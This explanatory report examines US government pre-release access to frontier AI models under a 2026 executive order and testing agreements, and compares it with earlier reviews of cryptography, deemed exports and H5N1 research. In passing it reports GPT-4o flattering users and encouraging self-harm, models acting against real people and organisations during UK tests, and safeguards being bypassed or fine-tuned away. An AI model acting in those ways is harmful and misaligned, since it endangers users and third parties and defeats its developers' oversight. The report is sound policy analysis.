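# Pre-release government access to frontier AI models, compared with earlier reviews of dual-use research

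## What it means to review dual-use work before release

Pre-release review is a government's examination of research or technology before its makers publish, sell or share it. Governments use it mainly for dual-use work, meaning knowledge or technology that serves both peaceful and harmful ends. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, notes that two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have also let the US government test their frontier models since 2024. Frontier models are AI models about as capable as the best that exist at the time. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed in June 2026, invites developers to let federal officials test such models before release. The arrangement is voluntary on paper, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Critics dispute that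 it is voluntary in practice, including the Center for American Progress, whose *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

The dispute over government review of AI models before release is new, but it has precedents in American science. Since the 1970s, federal agencies have reviewed cryptography research, the sharing of technical knowledge with foreigners, and papers on dangerous pathogens. Enough time has passed to see how those reviews went.

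### Dual-use work

Export lawyers use the term "dual-use" narrowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security is the Commerce Department office that runs most US export controls. Its *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (Export Administration Regulations) describes a dual-use item as one with both civil applications and military, terrorist or mass-destruction applications. Biologists and AI researchers apply the term more loosely, to ideas as well as goods and to harm by criminals as well as by armies.

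A cipher scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them. The same algorithm can keep both a bank's transfers and a hostile army's orders private.

Export controls can apply to know-how. Suppose an engineer in California teaches a visiting foreign researcher to make gallium nitride chips, which are used in both phone chargers and military radar. If the technique is on the government's control list, the lesson itself may need a licence, even though nothing is shipped abroad. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guidance page from the national accelerator laboratory at Stanford, lists reading plans, talking and hands-on training among the ways to transfer controlled technology.

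The standard example of dual-use research in biology dates from 2011, when two research teams submitted papers on how they had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Public-health laboratories could use the list of mutations to watch for dangerous strains in the wild, but someone who wanted to cause a pandemic could try to build the same mutations into a virus.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that one had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model could also write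 exploits, working attacks built on a flaw. Knowledge of a flaw lets maintainers repair it or attackers break in, depending on who learns of it first. Anthropic kept the model off general sale and gave it to eleven partner organisations and to over 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

An expert can read a manuscript or inspect a cipher and judge what it would let people do, but a model, unlike the other three examples, consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way. Officials learn what a model can do by running it, so the argument over AI is about access rather than about submitting a text.

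### Asking, licensing, forbidding

A government worried about dual-use work can ask to see it before release. Officials may warn the maker, suggest cuts or ask for a delay, but the maker can lawfully publish anyway. Executive Order 14409 sets up this kind of voluntary review. Makers may still feel pressure to comply, particularly when the request comes from an agency that also buys their products or controls their exports. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray expected that the order's review windows and other mechanisms might become "de facto compliance expectations".

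A licence requirement reverses the default. The maker may not release the work until an official agrees, so it stays unpublished or unsold for as long as the official delays. Governments can get much the same result by contract. Central Intelligence Agency officers promise to submit their later writings for review, and the Supreme Court enforced such a promise in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). An agency that funds research can write a similar condition into the grant.

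The government can also forbid release outright, usually through a court. It did so in 1979, when a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article that the government said would reveal information about nuclear weapons.

Under punishment afterwards, by contrast, the state allows the work to be released and prosecutes anyone who uses it to break the law. Hacking is a federal crime whether or not the hacker used an AI model, and the June order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize such cases. Prosecutors have to prove that someone has already committed a crime, and the penalty falls on the person who misused the work rather than on its author. But prosecution comes after the damage, and a foreign intelligence service will not appear for trial. Review before release avoids both problems, but it requires the state to act on a forecast of harm, often a secret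 one, when nobody has yet done anything wrong.

American law distrusts prior restraints, which are government orders that stop speech before publication rather than penalise it afterwards. The Supreme Court has said that the threat of later punishment "chills" speech, while a prior restraint "freezes" it, at least for a time. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech and Press* (2014) divides prior restraints into statutes that require people to get a licence before they speak and court orders against particular speech. A government request to see work before publication is neither, if the author really can refuse.

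Distrust of prior restraint goes back to England, where until 1695 nobody could lawfully print anything without approval from state or church. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of Expression in the United States* traces the American doctrine to the fight against that system. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court voided, by five votes to four, a law under which judges could bar a newspaper from printing further scandal. In 1971 it refused, by six to three, to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. But at least five of the justices in the 1971 case accepted that some prior restraints could be constitutional, and Justice Stewart would have allowed one where disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A screening scheme can also survive if it has enough procedural safeguards.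 The Congressional Research Service names two: the censor carries the burden of proof, and must within a short fixed time either grant the licence or go to court.

These protections apply to speech, and lawyers dispute how far a cipher's source code or a model's parameters count as speech. *Prior Restraint Cases*, an encyclopedia page from Middle Tennessee State University, identifies *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997) as the leading case on encryption. No court has yet issued a comparable ruling on AI models.

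### What release means, and whether anyone can undo it

A scientific paper is released when it is published. Under the export rules, release can be much less than publication. According to the text reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15*, a single conversation with a foreign person can count, as can a foreign person's look at certain equipment. Neither kind of release can be undone, because people can't be made to forget what they have learned.

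Not all AI models behave like this. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a range of access, from models that a company keeps for its own staff, through models that customers use over the internet, to models whose parameters, data and code are all public. The most important boundary is where the trained parameters, or weights, become available for download.

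Until a release crosses that boundary, the model stays on computers the developer controls. Users send requests and receive answers but never get a copy of the model, so the developer can watch for abuse, block customers, add safeguards or switch the model off. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give an example from April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version.

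Governments can also order a company to cut off access to a hosted model. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released two models called Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that both models would become unavailable to all customers, and the company later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It restored general access to Fable 5 on July 1. A hosted model can therefore be withdrawn within hours, but users keep what they have already obtained from it, including exploits that still work.

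An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues found was downloaded over 3 million times a month from the website Hugging Face. If OpenAI took down its page, the downloaded copies would remain. People who have copies can also remove the safeguards, either by deleting the external filters or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on their own examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that these releases cannot be rolled back wholesale.

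Review before release is therefore an early check for a hosted model, since mistakes can still be corrected later, but it is close to the last check for an open-weight model, as it was for a paper about a cipher or a virus. The two kinds of model are also close in ability. In August 2025, OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on questions about the practical know-how of dangerous biology, and it scored within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, so a capability that reviewers hold back in one hosted model may be free to download within a year.

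### The three older regimes

The first of these reviews were in cryptography. From the late 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government communications, took an interest in academic papers on ciphers, and it later reviewed papers that authors sent voluntarily. Exporting encryption products and code required a license, first from the State Department and, from the end of 1996, from the Commerce Department. The government dropped most of these restrictions in 2000.

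The second regime covers people more than documents. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department has licensed such releases in roughly the same way since the 1990s, though research meant for open publication is generally exempt.

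Security review of biology papers developed after the anthrax letters of 2001. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts the government set up in 2004, advised on particular manuscripts, most famously the two H5N1 papers in 2011 and 2012. It could make recommendations but could not block publication. From 2012, federal funding agencies also screened research projects they paid for, before any manuscript existed.

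### Questions that one can check

Whether review "works" is too vague to settle because it combines two questions that can have different answers. The first is whether the reviewer detects what is dangerous. A reviewer can fail by clearing dangerous work or by flagging harmless work. False alarms are easier to find in the historical record, since an agency that missed something has little reason to publicise it.

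The question of containment is whether holding the work back keeps it from adversaries, who may still steal it, work it out for themselves or buy it from a supplier in another country. In the *Progressive* case, the government may have been right that the article was dangerous, but the injunction ended when the same information appeared elsewhere.

The directive of June 12, 2026, which used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two models, raises the same doubt. It followed a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the suspension kept very little from anyone. Containment is also usually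 partial. A one-month delay may help a good deal, but only if software maintainers hear of the flaws and use the month to repair them. An assessment of a review should therefore measure how long it delayed access and what people did in that time.

Review can also have a chilling effect, which means that people give up lawful research or publication because they fear a rule or its enforcement. This is separate from the rule's direct effect on what it forbids. When Fable 5 became unavailable, foreign users lost access as a direct effect of the directive, but American customers lost it too, though the directive did not bar them. A university lawyer can affect research in a similar way by advising scientists to avoid permitted work that comes close to what a rule forbids. The signs of a chilling effect are projects that scientists abandoned, work that they moved to another country, and laboratories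 or conferences that excluded foreigners. Abandoned work is the hardest to count because it produces no paper.

Capture means using a review to serve one's own interests instead of its stated purpose. Firms can capture a review by shaping rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot, or by securing early access. Just Security, a legal journal, advised readers of the June order to focus less on how it restricts industry than on how it empowers industry and the White House together.

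The reviewing agency also has interests. Ropes & Gray noted that the order has an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial AI. The NSA defends American systems, but it also breaks into foreign ones, and a software flaw helps with that only until it is fixed. One can therefore ask whether an agency passed on what it learned or kept it, and whether it tried to suppress work that threatened its mission more than the public.

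The remaining worry is that political leaders will misuse the review. The James Madison Institute predicted that any point at which officials can hold up a model will become a political tool for later administrations, however good the original intentions. Some observers already suspected political motives in June 2026. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* recalled the government's bad relations with Anthropic and found it hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. They had not confirmed this, and motives are hard to prove. It is easier to check whether officials had a published standard and applied it in the same way to companies in and out of favour.

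## How the US government gets pre-release access to AI models

### Testing by agreement

The US government first got regular access to unreleased AI models in August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute, then a new unit of the Commerce Department, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their major models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the unit the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. On May 5, 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Officials had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to match new directives from the Commerce Secretary, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Axios' *U.S. ramps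 up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the expanded testing a sharp change for a White House that had put fast innovation ahead of guardrails.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model that customers can't buy, with the safeguards reduced or removed. A commercial model refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who asks it to break into a power company's network and gets a refusal can't tell whether the model is capable of doing it. Testing without the safeguards shows what the model can do, and therefore what an attacker could use it for if the safeguards failed. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. Those agencies send feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

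By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST said that some were of state-of-the-art models that their developers had still not released. The agreements also cover tests after release, and NIST did not break down the total or name the models, so it is unclear how many evaluations took place before release. NIST described the purpose of the agreements as sharing information, encouraging voluntary improvements to products and keeping the government informed about AI capabilities. It did not mention any power to delay a model. Later in May the Commerce Department's web page about the three new agreements disappeared. Reuters could not establish why, according to its story on ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

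Britain has a similar body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in 2023. It tests models with developers' agreement and has no regulatory power to block a release. Anthropic listed both UK AISI and the US government among the outside groups that tried to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. In July 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and without some of their main filters against hacking (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The institute then disclosed that the models had acted against real people and organisations during the tests.

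If either body finds something alarming before a launch, it can do little more than tell the developer and the rest of its government, which may have other powers. The US government used one of its other powers in June 2026.

### The June order, step by step

Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 set up a second route to unreleased models. Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to build a secret test of how well AI models can hack and a voluntary framework through which developers could submit models. The order put three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War through the Director of the NSA, and Homeland Security through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They must consult the Commerce Department, but the section does not mention CAISI, the Commerce unit that ran the earlier testing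 agreements.

The process starts with a benchmark, a standard set of tasks on which testers can score any model. A cyber benchmark might ask a model to find a flaw in a program and write a working exploit for it. Officials must also set the threshold of ability above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The benchmarking process is classified, though officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The secrecy is reasonable because developers cannot train a model to do well or badly on tasks they have never seen, and foreign governments do not learn which abilities concern US officials. But it also means that a developer cannot work out alone whether its next model will exceed the threshold.

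Only "advanced cyber capabilities" count towards the threshold, so a model that was exceptionally good at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking would fall outside section 3. CAISI could still examine it under its own agreements.

The Director of the NSA then decides whether a model is covered. The Director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but does not need their consent. A developer can ask for a decision while the model is still in development. The order sets no deadline for the decision and provides no way to appeal it. Designation does not by itself oblige the developer to do anything.

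The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which are organisations that may use the model before general release. The framework has to include rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk (the danger that somebody with legitimate access leaks or steals the model). The precaution makes sense because stolen weights would be as hard to recall as openly released ones.

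The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to let defenders find and repair flaws in important systems before attackers have the same tool. Section 2 of the order supports this by directing Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that will check reported software flaws and coordinate the distribution of repairs. Neither section specifies what happens if the developer and the government disagree about a partner.

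Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. A developer that never contacts the government therefore breaks no rule in the order. But the disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order did not prevent Commerce from using its export-control powers against Anthropic ten days later.

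### When the public would get a model

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. The public gets it after them, and the order does not specify how long after. News reports often shorten the arrangement to "30 days before release", as though everyone could use the model on day 31.

Suppose the NSA has already designated a model and the government gets access on September 1. If officials use the full 30 days, partners can get access on October 1. OpenAI's partner stage for GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days in the summer of 2026. At that pace, the public would get the new model on October 14, about six weeks after the government. Anthropic moved more slowly, giving partners Mythos Preview in April and releasing Fable 5, a later model with strong safeguards, to the public in June. With a two-month partner stage, the public would get the new model in early December.

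The government's access period may add little delay, because developers usually spend the weeks before a launch testing and fixing the model themselves, and the government can test at the same time. A developer can also offer fewer than 30 days. But the time the NSA needs to designate a model is added to the access period unless the developer requests the designation early.

*White House delay on AI testing order raises regulatory risk*, from the financial news site Traders Union, described an earlier draft that called for a voluntary 90-day review. The administration postponed it because of concerns about the policy. The length of the review matters more in AI than in most industries. If open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, as the estimates in the previous section suggest, a 30-day review uses up between a twelfth and a sixth of that lead, and a 90-day review uses up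 between a quarter and a half.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The first large test of the government's attitude came before the framework existed. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners who used it to defend software. US officials had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards, so they knew about the model before its release.

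On June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a specific activity. This one imposed the ban on foreign access as a worldwide licence requirement. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called such a requirement on these grounds unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada soon sued to overturn the requirement.

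Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only spoken evidence. The company thought the concern was the Amazon researchers' bypass, and it switched off both models for everyone.

Access came back in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then restore the model to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter left the requirement on Fable 5 in place, so the version with fewer safeguards was back in use while the more heavily guarded version was not. This makes more sense if the decision depended on who would use the model rather than how dangerous it was, since officials knew who the Mythos users were.

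On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the export controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the reason given, an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export law, diversion means that goods end up with the wrong user. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also refused harmless requests more often. Fable 5 returned to general use on July 1, after 19 days.

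Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to several things, including proactively detecting and addressing security risks, the German broadcaster DW reported. Anthropic published its own list of commitments the same day. It promised to give the government expanded early access to any new model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It also promised to have its engineers work with the government's evaluators, to set aside computing power for their tests, and to show officials its reports on hackers and other misusers before publishing them. Some of this was new, and the rest continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic had asked for a transparent process, set out in statute, through which the government could block unsafe models. By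 the end of the month, the company had a closer working relationship with the government, but there was still no such process.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's experience was milder and may be a better guide to how the government will usually behave. The company had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both part of the White House, then asked OpenAI to limit the initial release to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

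OpenAI complied on June 26, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5. Altman called it "bad news" in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes, and said the company had planned an open launch. About 20 companies got the model. Accounts differ on whether the government approved them. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that it had approved each company's participation. OpenAI wrote only, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which could mean that the government approved the companies or was merely told about them. According to Axios, OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the launch, but not that officials would have to approve each customer.

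The company complied but wrote that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from the people who defend computer systems. It described its compliance as a short-term step towards a wider release while the administration worked out a repeatable procedure for later models.

On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI announced that night that the public launch would follow on July 9. "Green light" suggests a permit, but Commerce is not publicly known to have sent OpenAI a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, and the two offices that made the request do not issue licences. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but Commerce had just forced a competitor to switch off its best models, which the Center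 for American Progress says made the request hard to refuse.

Neither episode followed the steps in section 3. Officials had not finished the benchmark, and nobody has reported that the NSA designated any of these models. The GPT-5.6 launch did resemble the order's plan, with the government getting access first, then partners, then everyone. In the Anthropic case, by contrast, the government acted after release, then allowed partners to regain access before the public.

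### The August framework

On Monday, August 3, the White House announced that it had completed the framework by the deadline. It would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. Nolan reported that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. Uninvited companies did not see the framework.

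Public information about the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources, and the fullest account is Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework reportedly defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. People briefed on it said it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". If the report is right, the framework differs from the order in two ways. Its category may be wider than the one in section 3, because "national security risks" could include biology or weapons as well as hacking, but it is narrower in that it covers only closed-source models.

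Those words exempt open-weight models. The framework reportedly adds that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once their developers have released them. The exemption is hard to reconcile with the purpose of pre-release review, because no company can withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it.

The exemption for open-weight models makes some practical sense, since most of them are behind the frontier and a threshold at the state of the art would cover few of them. Nolan pointed out that it also leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, but those developers were never likely to submit models to a voluntary American scheme before release. The exemption is harder to justify for American open-weight developers, who could take part and whose models can come close to the frontier. Some observers thought it would help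 these companies because they would face fewer hurdles than the leading developers. Others feared it would hurt them because customers would come to prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Some companies did not know whether they were allowed to submit an open-weight model voluntarily.

The exemption may not last. At the August 4 meeting, officials told industry representatives that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, Mitchell (2026) reported the next day in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

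During the 30-day review, the models would reportedly sit in high-security environments, with detailed logs of everyone who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, and "employees" would have limited access. Axios did not specify whose employees, but Nolan took the word to mean the developer's own staff. On that reading, the rule would protect against theft but also restrict the company's own use of the model, and the company could lose a month's use of its best tool. AI companies use their new models internally, often for weeks before launch, to write code and do research. Most proposals for regulation have ignored that period, and a limit on staff access would be one of the first government restrictions on such use.

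Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Test results are then more likely to apply to the released model, since an early version may lack some of its abilities or safeguards. But the developer also has less work left to do during the review, so a company that submits a nearly finished model on September 1 may spend most of the month waiting.

The order does not require officials to publish the framework, and they have not done so. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that it was still unavailable. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records, and the government handed over 132 pages in mid-September. AI critic Gary Marcus's post *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026)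 described the disclosure as "very partly" revealing the framework. At the end of October, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents despite an agreement the two sides reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Foreign testers

The framework's secrecy leaves allied governments unsure how it applies to them. In August, nobody outside the process knew whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and Britain did not respond. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments at all.

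In September, the US government asked that its own testers see new models before UK AISI does. Before June, both had tested Fable 5 in the weeks leading up to its launch. If the US testers go first and receive a nearly finished model, UK AISI must either test in the days left before launch or ask the developer to postpone. It can't insist on a delay because it depends on developers' goodwill.

### The White House Accord and the NSA's role

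On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use the term for AI, without changing AI's legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). CAISI also changed its name, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By November, officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

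Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, the Accord's first deadline. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Unlike the June order, which covers when officials see a model, these commitments cover how a company supervises itself. An auditor could still learn things that a 30-day test would miss, such as whether a company follows its own safety procedures after the evaluators leave. The value of the audits will depend largely on what the standards require and whether auditors report to anyone besides the company that pays them.

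The government's practice may already go further than any of these documents. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote on December 6 that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. VandeHei also wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models", and compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". The article was still broadly approving, and VandeHei argued that no other federal agency has the staff to test the best models and handle a sudden crisis in encryption.

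This is the most serious claim made about the arrangement, but the evidence for it is thin. VandeHei named no models and gave no source for that sentence. "Pulled back" might refer to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were public knowledge. "Rejected" is harder to match with any public event. It could mean a formal refusal, or a conversation after which a company decided to wait. A company that shelved a model would have little reason to announce it.

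Two days later, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI and disputed reports that it had asked companies to pause research into code-breaking (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Outsiders cannot check either account because no rejected model has been named.

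## The main positions on pre-release access

Few people in the debate over pre-release access deny that the best AI models can be dangerous. The debate is about how much power officials should have over a release and who should give them that power. Some think voluntary agreements are enough. Others believe the government has already turned those agreements into a licence without asking Congress. A third group wants Congress to create a limited power to block releases, and a fourth thinks the current review is too weak to prevent a disaster. Several people and companies fit more than one group, and OpenAI's position shifted during 2026.

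### Agreements are enough

The White House and CAISI maintain that the government can get the access it needs by asking developers for it, and five leading developers have signed testing agreements on that basis. When NIST announced the three newest agreements in May 2026, CAISI director Chris Fall called rigorous independent measurement "essential to understanding frontier AI and its national security implications", as MeriTalk reported. Officials can do that measurement with access to a model, without the power to forbid its release.

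Supporters argue that government testers can find faults that a company's own staff would miss. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists federal resources that no company can copy, including classified intelligence, secure computing environments and expertise in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. For example, an intelligence agency might know that a hostile group can break into a power company's office computers but cannot get from there to the machines that control the grid. The agency could then test whether a new model supplies the missing step. The developer would not know which step to test, and the agency might be unable to tell the developer without exposing a source.

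Early access also gives defenders time. If everyone gets a powerful hacking tool on the same day, an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a hospital has to find its flaws, test the repairs and install them on every machine. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, uses a colleague's phrase, "defenders window", for the limited period before attackers have equally good tools.

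The case against requiring a licence is partly practical. A developer that doesn't need one can show testers an unfinished model and admit its weaknesses without giving officials a reason to refuse approval. The developer and the government can also rewrite an agreement quickly, as CAISI did with its 2024 agreements, whereas Congress may take years to pass a statute.

Fear of delay also shaped the June order. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March, persuaded Trump in May to postpone signing it. Sacks dropped his opposition once officials cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

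Some people can support voluntary testing agreements without supporting the order. Turner Loesel defended such testing in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), written for the James Madison Institute and dated May 7, before Trump signed the order. Loesel suggested that developers could agree to show CAISI any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release, giving the government time to identify threats and coordinate a response, and saw no need for new legislation. This review period is close to the order's 30 days, but Loesel wanted CAISI to do the testing and objected to a plan, then under discussion, to give the NSA and a White House office first access.

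Of the older regimes, this view most resembles the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers and the biosecurity board's advice on the H5N1 papers, because the authors made the final decision in both. If those reviews worked, it was because most scientists listen when someone shows them a real danger.

OpenAI accepts much of this reasoning but would make the testing compulsory. In the paper it published on June 2, the day of the order, it proposed that Congress first give CAISI enough staff and equipment and then require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend fixes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish the findings and its response. OpenAI also wanted a civilian scientific body to do this work, whereas the White House had put the NSA in charge, as SiliconANGLE pointed out in *In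 policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would stop a slow or hostile office from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it would also let models through unexamined if the office were short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most of what the scheme needs does not exist yet and policymakers would have to build much of it.

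By September OpenAI, one of the first two companies to sign a testing agreement, was no longer arguing that such agreements were sufficient. Lehane wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and asked Congress to act before it adjourned.

### A licence that no legislature enacted

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, gave the fullest statement of the opposing view in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay that also appeared in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He published it on June 26, the day OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. He disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI and that he had a tie to Fathom, an organisation that promotes the kind of private auditor he recommends.

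Ball warned about catastrophic risks while in government, and he thinks officials are right that something must be done. But he objects that they created "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", a phrase of his quoted in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Nobody knew what a company had to do to get a licence, including the officials who were in effect granting it. He expected them to refuse every request for a general release until they had a standard that reassured them. They might not write a good one soon, because nobody he knew in the administration had worked on frontier AI, and CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis.

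He was too pessimistic about the refusals. Officials cleared both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within two weeks, about a month before they finished the framework. But they published no standard, so the next developer still didn't know what would satisfy them.

Ball also expects restriction to make AI less safe. Anthropic had released Fable 5 with very cautious safeguards, and he thinks it could have refined them quickly by watching how large numbers of people used the model, which was impossible with the model switched off. He thinks defenders benefit from AI only when it spreads widely, since nobody knows in advance which organisations will find the best uses for it. In his view, if officials confine the best models to a few approved users, those users will mostly be the already powerful, including the federal government, and the public won't be able to see what they do.

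Ball's economic argument is that developers recover much of the cost of training a model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall, so each week of delay leaves them less time to do so. The loss would be smaller if every rival faced the same delay, but foreign and open-weight developers do not. Investors have also paid for data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell their models to the whole world. Ball considers a market panic plausible if investors come to doubt that.

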